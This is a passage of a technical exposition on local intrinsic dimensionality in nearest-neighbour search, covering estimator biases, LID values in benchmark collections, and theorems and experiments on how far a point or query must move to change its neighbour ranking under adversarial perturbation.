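The Hill formula is very sensitive to tiny distances. An exact copy of the query has distance 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the estimate becomes 0. If the query is itself a stored point, the program must leave it out of its own neighbour list. For the same reason, the subsets in the bagging study were drawn without replacement, so that no point would appear twice.

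A near-copy distorts the estimate almost as much. In the example, replacing the distance 0.80 with 0.001 lowers the estimate from 8.8 to 0.56, with 4 as the numerator in both cases. A larger neighbourhood reduces the effect but does not remove it. Among 100 neighbours with a true LID of 8.8, one point at a thousandth of the radius w lowers a typical estimate to about 5.5, while one point at half the radius lowers it only to about 8.4.

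Rounding also breaks the assumption that distances vary continuously. Two of the collections Furon studied store each coordinate as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the squared distances are also whole numbers and ties can occur. He found that the power-law model still fitted well, and concluded that rounding does little harm if the steps are fine enough. At a distance of 200, the next possible distance is only 0.0025 larger.

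Mixtures of different kinds of neighbours are harder to detect. The 100 stored items nearest to a web search might include a few that match it and many that are close by chance, and the distances of the two groups may follow different power laws. Furon argues that a few matches change the estimate little, because it averages over all 100 distances, but the nearest neighbours can then be much closer than the estimate implies. In three collections, his test of how far a point must move to gain rank produced more large values than predicted. He suspected that these collections contained such mixtures but had no way to confirm it.

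Furon also found that his model fitted less well where the estimated LID was below 10, and attributed this to inaccurate estimates. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to be the cause, because the relative error is the same at every ℓ when the power law holds. Near-copies and mixtures are a more plausible explanation, since they lower the estimate and also break the power law.

### Values in common data sets

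Aumüller and Ceccarello estimated LID from 100 neighbours in six collections that researchers often use to compare search programs.

| Collection | Stored points | Coordinates | Mean LID | Median LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 65,000 | 784 | 13.9 | 13.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 65,000 | 784 | 15.4 | 13.8 |
| GLOVE (word vectors) | 1,183,514 | 100 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| SIFT (image descriptors) | 1,000,000 | 128 | 19.4 | 19.0 |
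| GNEWS (word vectors) | 3,000,000 | 300 | 21.0 | 20.0 |
| GLOVE-2M (word vectors) | 2,196,018 | 300 | 25.8 | 23.2 |

In every collection, the distribution of LID over queries had a long tail of high values, so a typical value does not reflect the minority of queries whose neighbours are much more tightly spaced. Amsaleg and colleagues also found that LID varied within collections. Using 1,000 neighbours, they found a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 1.9 for ALOI, a set of colour photographs of objects described by 641 coordinates. For a billion SIFT descriptors, the mean was 12.3 and the standard deviation 3.0.

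Furon's estimates cover a wider range. They are often above 30 for features that a neural network extracted from the ImageNet and CIFAR image collections, and often below 5 for three collections of a billion points each: DEEP, which consists of features from web images, and MSTuring and MSSPACEV, which encode web documents and searches. Furon suspected mixtures in these three collections, so near-copies may account for some of the low estimates. The figures are only roughly comparable because he used 1,000 neighbours for ImageNet and CIFAR but 100 for the billion-point collections.

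### Search difficulty

Aumüller and Ceccarello tested whether LID predicts how hard it is to find a query's neighbours. Search programs for large collections save time by comparing the query with only some of the stored points, so they can miss true neighbours. A program's recall is the share of true neighbours it returns. For each collection, the researchers chose 10,000 queries with the lowest LID, 10,000 around the median and 10,000 with the highest, and ran five search programs on them.

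Every program took longer to reach the same recall when LID was higher. LID also separated easy queries from hard ones more sharply than two alternatives, the ratio of the mean distance to a near neighbour's distance and the growth between the 10th and 20th neighbours. Wrong points returned for high-LID queries were usually only slightly farther away than the true neighbours, while those returned for low-LID queries were much farther away.

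These results required a reasonably large neighbourhood. When Aumüller and Ceccarello estimated LID from 10 neighbours instead of 100, queries with extreme LID values mostly kept their rank, but many in the middle changed places. With 5 neighbours on GNEWS, the queries labelled easy were harder than those labelled medium.

LID was less reliable for comparing collections. SIFT has a higher median LID than GLOVE (19.0 versus 17.6), yet it was easier to search, and its hardest queries were about as difficult as GLOVE's medium ones. Part of the discrepancy may come from the distance measures, which were Euclidean for SIFT and cosine for GLOVE. A common form of cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, equals half their squared Euclidean distance after both are scaled to length 1. Squaring distances halves LID, so if the researchers used this form, GLOVE's median corresponds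 to about 35 on the Euclidean scale, well above SIFT's.

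## How far a point must move to climb another point's ranking

When a point moves, its distance to every other point changes, so its effect on neighbour lists is hard to follow in general. The effect is simple when a single point moves straight towards another, the anchor, while the anchor and all its other neighbours stay fixed. Only one distance in the anchor's ranking then changes, and the power law for small distances is enough to estimate how much it must change for the moving point to reach a given rank.

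### A straight move towards the anchor

Suppose the moving point starts at distance x from the anchor, where it has rank m. The point at the target rank j, a smaller number than m, lies at distance t from the anchor. A straight move of length s brings the moving point to distance x − s, and no move of the same length in another direction brings it closer. It overtakes the point at rank j once x − s is less than t. Dividing by x turns this into a condition on the relative perturbation δ = s/x:

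$$\delta > 1 - \frac{t}{x}.$$

This much is geometry and needs no assumption about the data. An estimate of t/x from the ranks alone requires the distance distribution F around the anchor. Of n stored points, about nF(t) lie within distance t and about nF(x) within distance x, so F(t)/F(x) is roughly j/m. Close to the anchor, the power law makes the same ratio approximately $(t/x)^\ell$. Setting the two equal gives

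$$\frac{t}{x} \approx \left(\frac{j}{m}\right)^{1/\ell}, \qquad \delta \approx 1 - \left(\frac{j}{m}\right)^{1/\ell}.$$

The number of stored points has dropped out. For large ℓ there is a simpler form. Since $(j/m)^{1/\ell}$ equals $e^{-\ln(m/j)/\ell}$, and $e^{-u}$ is close to 1 − u when u is small,

$$\delta \approx \frac{\ln(m/j)}{\ell}.$$

The table applies both formulas to a climb from rank 100 to rank 1.

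| LID at the anchor | δ from 1 − (j/m)^(1/ℓ) | δ from ln(m/j)/ℓ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The point must move 60 per cent of the way to the anchor when ℓ = 5, but only 9 per cent when ℓ = 50. The logarithmic form always overestimates the value. It is far off at ℓ = 5 but within 5 per cent at ℓ = 50.

Furon points out that LID affects the result more than the ranks do, because the ranks enter only through a logarithm. Climbing to rank 1 from rank 10,000 means passing a hundred times as many points as climbing from rank 100, but at ℓ = 50 this raises δ only from 0.09 to 0.17. Halving ℓ instead has about the same effect.

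The five distances used earlier to illustrate the Hill estimator (0.80, 0.88, 0.93, 0.97 and 1.00) provide a small check on the formula. The point at rank 5 must cover 0.20 of its distance to overtake the nearest point. The formula gives 0.17 with the LID estimate of 8.8 and 0.22 with the estimate of 6.6.

### Ranking the query among the target's neighbours

The calculation is the same whichever of the two points is the query. In Furon's original problem, the anchor is the query, and an attacker moves a stored point towards it. Amsaleg and colleagues, in *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack*, keep the stored points fixed and let the attacker move the query towards a chosen stored point, the target. They rank the target among the query's neighbours (the query-centric ranking) and the query among the target's neighbours (the target-centric ranking).

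In the target-centric case, the target is the anchor. Only the query moves, so the formula applies directly. The query's rank in the target's list matters when, for example, a program accepts a match between two items only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours. An ordinary k-NN classifier instead uses the query's own list, and moving the query changes every distance in that list. Amsaleg and colleagues addressed this harder case in a 2016 theorem.

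In the formula, ℓ is the LID at the anchor. In the target-centric case the anchor is the target, so ℓ describes distances from the target, and an estimate made at the query is only a substitute. Amsaleg and colleagues justify the substitution by letting the number of stored points grow while the rank m stays fixed. The query and the target then come ever closer together, and their LID values converge if LID varies continuously with position.

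*Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2021) restates the conditions for this continuity. Every location near the point must have a smooth distance distribution, with nonzero probability at every small distance. LID must exist and be positive at each location. As the locations converge to the point, their distance distributions and LID values must also converge.

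Real data can break these conditions. In the earlier example of a plane of data, a query slightly above the plane has no LID, but a target on the plane has LID 2. The target-centric formula still works with ℓ = 2, provided the neighbours are close enough to the target for the power law to hold. An LID estimate from the query's neighbours could be several times higher, which would make the target's ranking look easier to change than it is.

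### Moving away from the anchor

An attacker may instead want a point to drop down the ranking, as in the earlier case of the forbidden picture. The target rank j is now larger than the starting rank m, and t is larger than x. The moving point must travel t − x directly away from the anchor, so

$$\delta \approx \left(\frac{j}{m}\right)^{1/\ell} - 1.$$

A drop from rank 1 to rank 100 takes δ of about 1.51, 0.58, 0.26 and 0.10 for ℓ = 5, 10, 20 and 50. These values are larger than those for the climb because δ is the gap between the two ranks divided by the distance to the point at rank 1 for the drop, but by the longer distance to the point at rank 100 for the climb. When LID is high, the two distances are nearly equal, so δ is almost the same in both directions.

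### The distribution of the required perturbation

The formula uses typical distances, but the neighbours of a particular anchor are a random sample. Furon works out how δ varies between samples. He assumes that the distances from the anchor are independent and share one distribution F, which follows a power law near zero. He assumes nothing else about the shape of the data.

His result has a short explanation. When the moving point has rank m, there are m − 1 other points closer to the anchor than x. For each of them, the probability of lying within a smaller distance r is F(r)/F(x), which is approximately $(r/x)^\ell$. If r is the actual distance of one of these points, the number $(r/x)^\ell$ is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The m − 1 points supply m − 1 such numbers, and the point at rank j supplies the j-th smallest. Statisticians know the distribution of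 the j-th smallest of m − 1 uniform random numbers as the Beta distribution with parameters j and m − j. So, as the number of stored points grows, δ converges in distribution to

$$\Delta = 1 - B^{1/\ell}, \qquad B \sim \mathrm{Beta}(j,\, m-j).$$

The mean of B is j/m, and putting that mean in place of B recovers the simple formula. Furon's appendix prints the mean as (m − j)/m, which belongs to 1 − B, but his later formulas use the correct value. The variance of B is

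$$\frac{j(m-j)}{m^2(m+1)}.$$

With m = 100, the standard deviation of B is 99 per cent of its mean for j = 1 and 30 per cent for j = 10, so the position of the nearest neighbour is much less predictable than that of the tenth.

Furon also derives the distribution of δ for a finite collection. The derivation uses the power law only in the last step, where n tends to infinity and the neighbours at ranks j and m both approach the anchor. If F followed an exact power law over the whole range, the Beta law would hold for any n. In a small collection of real data, the neighbours may be too far from the anchor for the approximation to be good.

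He reports finding no closed form for the mean of Δ and approximates it with a series. The standard formula for the moments of a Beta distribution does supply one:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = 1 - \frac{\Gamma(j+1/\ell)\,\Gamma(m)}{\Gamma(j)\,\Gamma(m+1/\ell)},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For the climb from rank 100 to rank 1 at ℓ = 20, the mean is 0.227, and Furon's series gives 0.224. Both are somewhat above the 0.206 of the simple formula. For the median he gives an approximation that holds when j is at least 2 and m at least j + 2:

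$$\Delta_{\text{median}} \approx 1 - \left(\frac{j - 1/3}{m - 2/3}\right)^{1/\ell}.$$

For a climb from rank 100 to rank 10 at ℓ = 20, this is 0.110, and the simple formula gives 0.109.

A similar law holds when the point moves away from the anchor, with δ converging to $B^{-1/\ell} - 1$, where B is distributed as Beta(m, j − m). This law holds only if the moving point comes from the same source as its competitors. A lightly edited copy of a stored picture fails this condition because it starts much closer to the original than the nearest unrelated picture would. If the copy starts at a tenth of the distance of the item at rank 100, it must move to ten times its starting distance to reach that rank, so δ is 9 at any LID.

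### Certain and probable changes of rank

Furon co-wrote *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* and presents his own proof as a refinement of its main result. Weerasinghe and colleagues summarise that result as an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that changes a point's rank from k to 1 or from 1 to k. On this reading, any perturbation at least as large as the bound should change the rank once the collection is large enough. Under the Beta law, however, a given perturbation does so only with some probability. Adding points to the collection does not remove this uncertainty, because δ converges to a distribution rather than a single number.

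Suppose m = 100 and j = 1. If the moving point advances by $\delta = 1 - (1/100)^{1/\ell}$, each of its 99 competitors has a 1 per cent chance of being closer to the anchor. The moving point therefore reaches rank 1 with probability $0.99^{99}$, or 37 per cent. This probability does not depend on LID because the choice of δ already accounts for ℓ. The moving point also has a 37 per cent chance of finishing at rank 2 and a 26 per cent chance of finishing at rank 3 or worse.

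The point must move farther to have a higher probability of reaching rank 1. It reaches rank 1 with probability p if it moves to a distance at which $(1-b)^{99} = p$, where b is the probability that a given competitor is closer. This requires a perturbation of $1 - b^{1/\ell}$.

| LID at the anchor | δ for 37% success | δ for 50% success | δ for 95% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
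| 10 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Furon notes that δ concentrates around its mean as ℓ increases, but the mean shrinks along with the spread. At ℓ = 50, the move needed for 95 per cent success is still about 1.6 times the one given by the simple formula, and the ratio approaches 1.64 for very large ℓ. The odds are closer to even for less ambitious targets. Moving by the formula's amount to climb from rank 100 to rank 10 succeeds about 46 per cent of the time.

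Whether the two results conflict depends on what "rank" means. In their 2016 report, Amsaleg and colleagues call a location the k-th neighbour of a point if k of the n sample points are expected to lie within the distance between them. Weerasinghe and colleagues also use an expected rank, which is n times the probability F at the relevant distance. The theorem therefore concerns the distribution F rather than a random sample, and a perturbation can change an expected rank with certainty but leave the rank in an actual collection unchanged. For example, a point with expected rank 1 has, on average, one stored point closer to the anchor, and it is the nearest only when there are none.

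An attacker who can see all the stored points can measure t and x, move slightly more than x − t, and succeed every time. The probabilities matter to someone who knows only the ranks and an estimate of LID, such as an attacker without access to the collection or an engineer trying to predict how vulnerable the stored points are.

### Furon's test on six collections

Furon compared the Beta law with distances in the six collections whose LID he had estimated. These were CIFAR, ImageNet and four collections of a billion points each: BigANN (SIFT image descriptors), DEEP, MSTuring and MSSPACEV. For each query he took the distances to the neighbours at ranks j and m and calculated δ = 1 − t/x. This tested the spacing of neighbours, but not whether an image can be altered so that its features land in the required place, which Furon left outside the scope of his work.

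Queries differ in LID, so their values of δ do not follow one common curve. Furon estimated ℓ for each query with the Hill estimator and converted its δ to a reference dimensionality of 10:

$$\tilde\delta = 1 - (1-\delta)^{\hat\ell/10}.$$

For example, a δ of 0.21 at an estimated LID of 20 becomes 0.37, the value the simple formula gives for the same climb at ℓ = 10. He then plotted the converted values from each collection against the predicted distribution. The climb was from rank 1,000 to rank 1 for CIFAR and ImageNet, from 100 to 1 for BigANN, and from 100 to 10 for DEEP, MSTuring and MSSPACEV.

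The measured curves followed the predictions closely. Those for CIFAR and ImageNet were shifted by about 0.03, which is small compared with the predicted mean of about 0.52. Furon attributes the shift to the size of these two collections, which are much smaller than the other four, and he saw the same shift in a comparison with a million points. He also thinned the billion-point collections to a tenth and a hundredth of their size and measured the greatest difference between the observed and predicted cumulative curves. Convergence to the limit was slow, as expected at high LID, where even a tenfold increase in data brings neighbours only slightly closer.

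Every measured curve was also either slightly more or slightly less lopsided than the theory predicts. Furon attributes this to noise in the LID estimates. The noise was hardly visible for CIFAR, ImageNet and BigANN, whose estimates rarely fell below 5, but it may account for an unusually heavy upper tail in DEEP.

The test is limited because the LID estimate and δ come from the same distances. A good fit shows that one power law describes the spacing from rank j to rank m, but it is weaker evidence that an LID estimate from one part of the data would predict the perturbation needed in another.

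In Furon's tests on DEEP, MSTuring and MSSPACEV, the model greatly underestimated how many queries required a large δ for a climb from rank 100 to rank 1. He suspects the cause is the mixture of true matches and chance neighbours described earlier, and the effect of j fits that explanation. If a query has a few true matches at very small distances, another point must move a long way to take rank 1 but can reach rank 10 without overtaking any of them. From the good fit at rank 10, Furon infers that the affected queries have more than one match but fewer than ten. He thinks such mixtures are less likely in CIFAR and ImageNet, where a picture of a dog matches hundreds of other dogs and its near neighbours are all of one kind.

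A single match can make the formula greatly underestimate the required δ. Suppose one matching document lies at a tenth of the distance of the document at rank 100, while the rest follow a power law with ℓ = 20. Overtaking the match takes a δ of 0.9. The match lowers the Hill estimate from 20 to about 14, but even with this lower estimate the formula gives only 0.28. Reaching rank 10 still takes a δ of about 0.11. A high LID estimate is therefore poor evidence that an attacker could displace a genuine match from the top of a list, although it may be a good guide to the δ needed to reach the ranks below.

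### Relative and absolute movement

The formula gives δ, a fraction of the starting distance x. The length of the move is

$$s \approx x\left(1 - \left(\frac{j}{m}\right)^{1/\ell}\right),$$

and x can itself depend on LID. Suppose the distances from the anchor follow F(r) = $r^\ell$ up to a radius of 1 and there are a million stored points. The point at rank m then typically lies at distance $(m/n)^{1/\ell}$.

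| LID at the anchor | Distance of rank 100 | Distance of rank 1 | Length of the move | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.158 | 0.063 | 0.095 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.631 | 0.501 | 0.130 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.912 | 0.871 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| 1,000 | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

As LID increases, the relative perturbation falls steadily, but the length of the move rises before it falls. When LID is low, the point at rank 100 is so close to the anchor that covering 90 per cent of the distance takes hardly any movement. At higher LID, the near neighbours lie closer to the edge of the ball and closer together. At first, their greater distance from the anchor lengthens the move more than their tighter spacing shortens it. The longest move is about 0.148, at an LID of about 11.

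When the perturbation has a fixed maximum length, finding the easiest anchor to attack requires the starting distance as well as the LID estimate. A perturbation of length 0.1 is enough for the typical climb at ℓ = 5 but not at ℓ = 20, although δ is three times as large at ℓ = 5. A length of 0.05 is enough at ℓ = 2 and ℓ = 100, but not at ℓ = 5 or ℓ = 20. If two anchors have rank-100 neighbours at the same distance, the anchor with higher LID requires the shorter move.

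The required move also depends on the number of stored points. Raising that number from a million to a billion leaves δ unchanged but multiplies typical neighbour distances by $1000^{-1/\ell}$. The required move shrinks from 0.130 to 0.092 at ℓ = 20, and from 0.009 to 0.0003 at ℓ = 2. The LID at which the move is longest rises from about 11 to about 18.

The eventual decline in the table depends on keeping the outer radius at 1 for every LID. In many data sets, distances grow as coordinates are added. For a standard Gaussian distribution with the anchor at its centre and a million stored points, the gap between the typical distances to the nearest and 100th-nearest points is about 0.36 in 10 dimensions, 0.65 in 100 and 0.71 in 1,000. It levels off near 0.73 without ever declining. The relative perturbation still falls, from 0.38 in 10 dimensions to 0.09 in 100 and 0.02 in 1,000.

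These relative values are larger than the 0.37, 0.045 and 0.005 that the formula gives when ℓ is set to the number of dimensions. As in the earlier Gaussian example, the near neighbours are too far from the centre for the limiting LID to apply, so ℓ is better estimated from the neighbours themselves. Even with accurate values of δ, an attacker who can move a point by 0.5 would typically complete the climb in 10 dimensions but not in 100 or 1,000.

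## How far a query must move to reorder its own neighbours

When the query moves towards a target, its distance to each of the other stored points changes by an amount that depends on that point's direction from the query. The distribution of distances from the starting position is therefore not enough to predict the query's new list of neighbours.

### Overtaking one rival

Suppose the target lies at distance v from the query, and another stored point, the rival, lies at a smaller distance u. Let θ be the angle between the two directions as seen from the query. If the query covers a fraction δ of the way to the target, its distance to the target falls to (1 − δ)v. By the law of cosines, its squared distance to the rival becomes u² + δ²v² − 2δuv·cos θ. The target is then the closer of the two if

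$$(1-\delta)^2 v^2 < u^2 + \delta^2 v^2 - 2\delta u v\cos\theta.$$

The terms in δ²v² cancel, which leaves

$$\delta > \frac{v^2-u^2}{2(v^2-uv\cos\theta)}.$$

When the query is equally far from the rival and the target, it lies on their perpendicular bisector, the flat boundary formed by all such points.

The table applies this formula to a target at rank 100 and a rival at rank 1, using their typical distances under the power law. The ratio u/v is 0.63 for ℓ = 10 and 0.91 for ℓ = 50.

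| Angle between target and rival | δ at ℓ = 10 | δ at ℓ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 30° | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 60° | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 90° | 0.30 | 0.084 |
| 180° | 0.18 | 0.044 |

At ℓ = 50, a target that moved towards a fixed query would need δ = 0.088. Moving the query instead takes half that if the rival is directly behind it, and almost the same amount if the rival and target lie in perpendicular directions from it. If the rival is directly in front, the query must pass it and reach the midpoint between rival and target. High LID makes this last case harder because both points are far from the query and close to each other.

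When data fill many dimensions evenly around the query, most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two directions has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, or 0.14 at ℓ = 50. A cosine of +0.14 raises δ only from 0.084 to 0.097.

The shortest move that brings the target closer than the rival is perpendicular to their bisector and has length (v² − u²)/(2D), where D is the distance between the rival and the target. Moving straight towards the target is easy to analyse but seldom the shortest option. At ℓ = 50, when the rival and the target lie in perpendicular directions from the query, the shortest move is 0.062v and the straight move is 0.084v. When the directions are 30° apart, the lengths are 0.17v and 0.40v. With several rivals, the shortest move depends on all their bisectors together, and finding it requires solving an optimisation problem.

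As noted earlier, a query cannot reorder two neighbours by moving less than half the gap between their distances from it. *Finite and Dynamic Stability Horizons for Nearest-Neighbor Future Structures* (2026) proves a version for data in which every point may move. The set of k nearest neighbours stays the same if every point moves less than a quarter of the gap in distance between the points inside the set and those outside it. The fraction is a quarter because both ends of each distance can move.

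*Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation* (2025) measures the robustness of a search by the size of the smallest perturbation of the query that changes its k nearest neighbours. For Euclidean distance, this size is at least half the gap between the distances to neighbours k and k + 1. With k = 5, this lower bound is typically about 1.8 per cent of the neighbour distance when the local intrinsic dimensionality ℓ is 5, and 0.18 per cent when ℓ is 50.

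### Overtaking every rival

For a target at rank m to become the nearest neighbour, the query must move until it is closer to the target than to any of the m − 1 points that started nearer. Points that started farther away than the target stay farther away, because the ball around the moved query that just reaches the target has radius (1 − δ)v and lies inside the original ball of radius v. The required δ is therefore the largest of the m − 1 values that the bisector formula gives.

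The probability of success has a simple form if the data fill a flat surface of dimension ℓ evenly near the query. Each rival is then equally likely to be anywhere in the original ball. The smaller ball around the moved query takes up a fraction $(1-\delta)^\ell$ of its volume, and the target is nearest if none of the rivals is in there. This has probability

$$\left(1-(1-\delta)^\ell\right)^{m-1}.$$

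The same expression applies when a target moves towards a fixed query. For evenly spread data, Furon's Beta law and the success rates calculated from it earlier therefore also apply when the query moves. If the data lie mostly on one side of the query, it may have to move much further, judging by the rows for 0° and 30°.

### The theorem of 2016

Amsaleg and colleagues proved a result that does not assume an even spread. They circulated it as a technical report in 2016 and presented it the next year at a workshop on information forensics in Rennes. The result concerns expected ranks, so the target starts at the distance v where F(v) = m/n. The aim is to move the query so that, on average, at most one stored point is closer to it than the target is.

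The proof begins with two balls, one around the original query with radius a and one around the target with radius b. Each radius is just large enough for the ball to contain probability 1/(2n). If the surfaces of the two balls cross, a third ball, centred on the moved query, can pass through the places where they cross. Its radius t satisfies

$$t^2 = (1-\delta)a^2 + \delta b^2 - \delta(1-\delta)v^2.$$

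The third ball lies entirely inside the other two taken together. To see why, write q for the original query, z for the target and y for the moved query. For any location p,

$$|p-y|^2 - t^2 = (1-\delta)\left(|p-q|^2-a^2\right) + \delta\left(|p-z|^2-b^2\right).$$

If p is in the third ball, the left-hand side is zero or negative, so at least one bracket on the right must be zero or negative too. This means p is in one of the first two balls. The third ball therefore has probability at most 1/(2n) + 1/(2n) = 1/n, so on average it contains at most one stored point.

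If the third ball also reaches the target, no more than one stored point on average is closer to the query than the target is. The target is at distance (1 − δ)v from the moved query, so the third ball reaches it when t ≥ (1 − δ)v. Substituting the formula for t² turns this into

$$\delta \ge \frac{v^2-a^2}{v^2-a^2+b^2}.$$

LID enters at the next step. The ball of radius a contains 1/(2m) as much probability as the ball of radius v, so the power law makes a/v approximately $(2m)^{-1/\ell}$. As n grows, the target approaches the query. Amsaleg and colleagues assume that LID is continuous at the query, in the sense described earlier for the target-centric case, and so b/v tends to the same value as a/v. The denominator then tends to v², and the threshold tends to $1-(2m)^{-2/\ell}$. In its final form, the theorem guarantees that for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a sample size beyond which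 any δ below 1/2 that satisfies

$$\delta \ge 1-(2m)^{-2/\ell}+\varepsilon$$

brings the target to expected rank 1 or better.

For m = 100 and ℓ = 50, the threshold is 0.19, more than twice the 0.084 needed to overtake one perpendicular rival. Most of the difference comes from the exponent, which is 2/ℓ instead of the 1/ℓ in the target-centric formula. Enclosing the third ball in two others, however the data are arranged, doubles the exponent. The rest of the difference comes from splitting the probability between two balls, which replaces m with 2m in the formula. With m, the threshold would be 0.17.

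When the data are evenly spread, the theorem's threshold is more than enough. At that threshold, the ball that reaches the target has only $1/(2m)^2$ of the original ball's volume. With m = 100, this fraction is 1 in 40,000, and the ball contains none of the other 99 points in 99.75 per cent of cases, whatever the value of ℓ.

The requirement that δ be below 1/2 limits where the theorem applies. The threshold is below 1/2 only if

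$$\ell > 2\log_2(2m),$$

which is 15.3 for m = 100 and 21.9 for m = 1,000. At lower LID the theorem does not guarantee that any move is long enough. MNIST, with a mean LID estimate of 13.9, is on the wrong side of the limit for a climb from rank 100.

*GradID* (2025), which uses intrinsic dimensionality to detect adversarial inputs, credits Amsaleg and colleagues with proving that the perturbation needed to flip a label is inversely proportional to intrinsic dimensionality. But the 2016 theorem is about ranks and does not mention labels, and its threshold is roughly inversely proportional to ℓ only when ℓ is large, where it is approximately 2·ln(2m)/ℓ.

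### What the continuity assumption excludes

A query above a plane of data, as in the earlier example, may have to move far if it heads straight towards a target to make it the nearest neighbour, even when its neighbours lie at nearly equal distances. Suppose the query is at height 1, with one stored point directly beneath it and the target 0.1 to the side of that point. The two distances are 1 and 1.005, a gap of only 0.5 per cent. A query moving straight towards the target must still cover half the distance before the target becomes the nearer of the two, however small the gap. The theorem does not cover this case because LID does not exist at the query's location. But a sideways move of just over 0.05, parallel to the plane, is enough to put the target first.

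The proof also assumes slightly more than the continuity conditions that Amsaleg and colleagues list, because it treats the probability within distance v of the target as nearly equal to the probability within distance v of the query once n is large. Suppose the query lies on a flat boundary where the density of the data doubles, and the target lies on the denser side, in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. LID is the same everywhere and the listed conditions hold, yet the ball around the target always contains a third more probability than the ball around the query. The effect is small at high LID because distance scales with the ℓ-th root of probability. In this example, with m = 100 and ℓ = 50, the two-ball threshold rises from 0.191 to 0.193.

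### Experiments

Amsaleg and colleagues first tested the theorem on Gaussian data with independent coordinates, where LID equals the number of dimensions at every location. They used between 10⁴ and 10⁹ stored points in 2 to 1,000 dimensions. For each of 100 queries, they recorded the smallest δ that made the 1,000th-nearest neighbour the nearest. The average δ fell as the number of dimensions or the number of points increased.

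At low and moderate dimensions, the average amount that queries had to move was mostly below the theoretical curve. Beyond about 100 dimensions, it was above the curve. The researchers also moved each query by exactly the amount on the curve and checked the target's new rank. The rank was 1 at low and moderate dimensions and then rose with dimension, though more slowly in larger samples.

The theorem as stated applies only when δ < 1/2, which for a climb from rank 1,000 requires an LID above 21.9. Four of the nine dimensions in the experiment (2, 5, 10 and 20) are too low, so agreement there does not test the theorem. Of the remaining five, only 50 is clearly below the crossing.

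The second experiment used a billion SIFT image descriptors and 10,000 queries, and required a neighbour to climb from rank 100 to rank 1. Amsaleg and colleagues estimated LID at each query from 100 neighbours and compared the required δ with the curve. The required δ was above the curve for only 22 queries, very close to the 25 or so that evenly spread data would produce at a failure rate of 0.25 per cent. Errors in the LID estimates could easily have changed the count, so the close match may be partly luck.

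Most of these queries probably had LID too low for the theorem to apply. The minimum for a climb from rank 100 is 15.3, and the same research group's earlier estimates for the billion descriptors had a mean of 12.3 and a standard deviation of 3.0. The result is good evidence that the formula describes SIFT data well, but much of that evidence comes from queries that the proof does not cover.

The other two collections had much higher LID estimates and far fewer points. For ImageNet, the researchers stored 1,281,167 training images as vectors of 4,096 features from a 19-layer neural network. For CIFAR-10, they stored 50,000 training images as vectors of 9,408 features. They used 10,000 test images as queries for each collection. In both cases the required δ fell as LID rose, but more slowly than the curve did. The curve ran through the middle of the measurements instead of above them.

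Amsaleg and colleagues attribute the crossing to the size of the collections. The directions of the neighbours may also contribute. Furon later found that the spacing of distances in ImageNet and CIFAR features fits the power law well, so the LID estimates are unlikely to be the whole problem. His test did not move the queries, so angles had no effect. Even if distances followed the power law exactly, with every rival at 60° to the target, about a fifth of queries would have to move more than the theorem's 0.19 to raise the target from rank 100 at ℓ = 50. With perpendicular rivals, almost no queries would have to move that far.

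### Dependence on sample size

The final formula does not contain the sample size n, but the theorem holds only when n is above some minimum, which can depend on the distribution, rank and tolerance. Amsaleg and colleagues point out that this minimum grows with LID, while an experiment keeps the number of points fixed. They also warn against applying the theorem to every query in a given data set, because it describes a tendency as the sample size grows.

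In a rough calculation for Gaussian data in 1,000 dimensions, a typical query is about 45 units from a random stored point. With 10⁴ stored points, its nearest neighbour is about 41.5 units away and its 1,000th-nearest about 43.6. With 10⁹ points, these distances are about 39.5 and 40.6. Any three random points in such data form a nearly equilateral triangle, so the rivals lie at about 60° to the target. The bisector formula then gives δ of about 0.09 for the smaller sample and 0.05 for the larger one, both above the theorem's threshold of 0.015.

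As in the earlier Gaussian examples, the neighbours are too far from the query for the limiting LID to apply. Most rivals would be perpendicular to the target only in a much smaller neighbourhood, and no real collection is large enough to have neighbours that close to the query.

At ℓ = 1,000 and m = 100, the threshold is about 0.011, so a tolerance ε of 0.05 would make up most of the guaranteed move. A useful guarantee at high LID therefore requires a small ε, which may require a larger sample.

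Amsaleg and colleagues conclude that vulnerability is inevitable for any kind of data as both its size and intrinsic dimensionality grow. The theorem supports this for expected ranks and relative perturbations, under its smoothness conditions. The experiments support a weaker claim over a wider range, since at fixed sample size the required δ fell as LID rose in every collection, including those where the numerical bound failed.

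### Other ranks and moves away from the target

The two-ball argument also works for target ranks other than 1. For a target expected rank of j, each of the two small balls may contain probability j/(2n), and the threshold becomes $1-(j/2m)^{2/\ell}$. For a change from rank 100 to rank 10 at ℓ = 50, the threshold is 0.11.

In *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack*, Amsaleg and colleagues extended the analysis to both the query-centric and the target-centric ranking, for moves toward and away from the target. Furon gives the main result as $1-(j/m)^{1/\ell}$, without the earlier theorem's doubled exponent or factor of 2. For a rise from rank 100 to rank 1 at ℓ = 50, this gives 0.088 instead of 0.19.

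If the data are evenly spread, the same formula holds when the query moves and we consider the query's own neighbour list. The ball around the query that reaches the target shrinks from radius v to (1 − δ)v, so the expected number of stored points in it falls from m to $m(1-\delta)^\ell$. Setting this equal to j gives $\delta = 1-(j/m)^{1/\ell}$.

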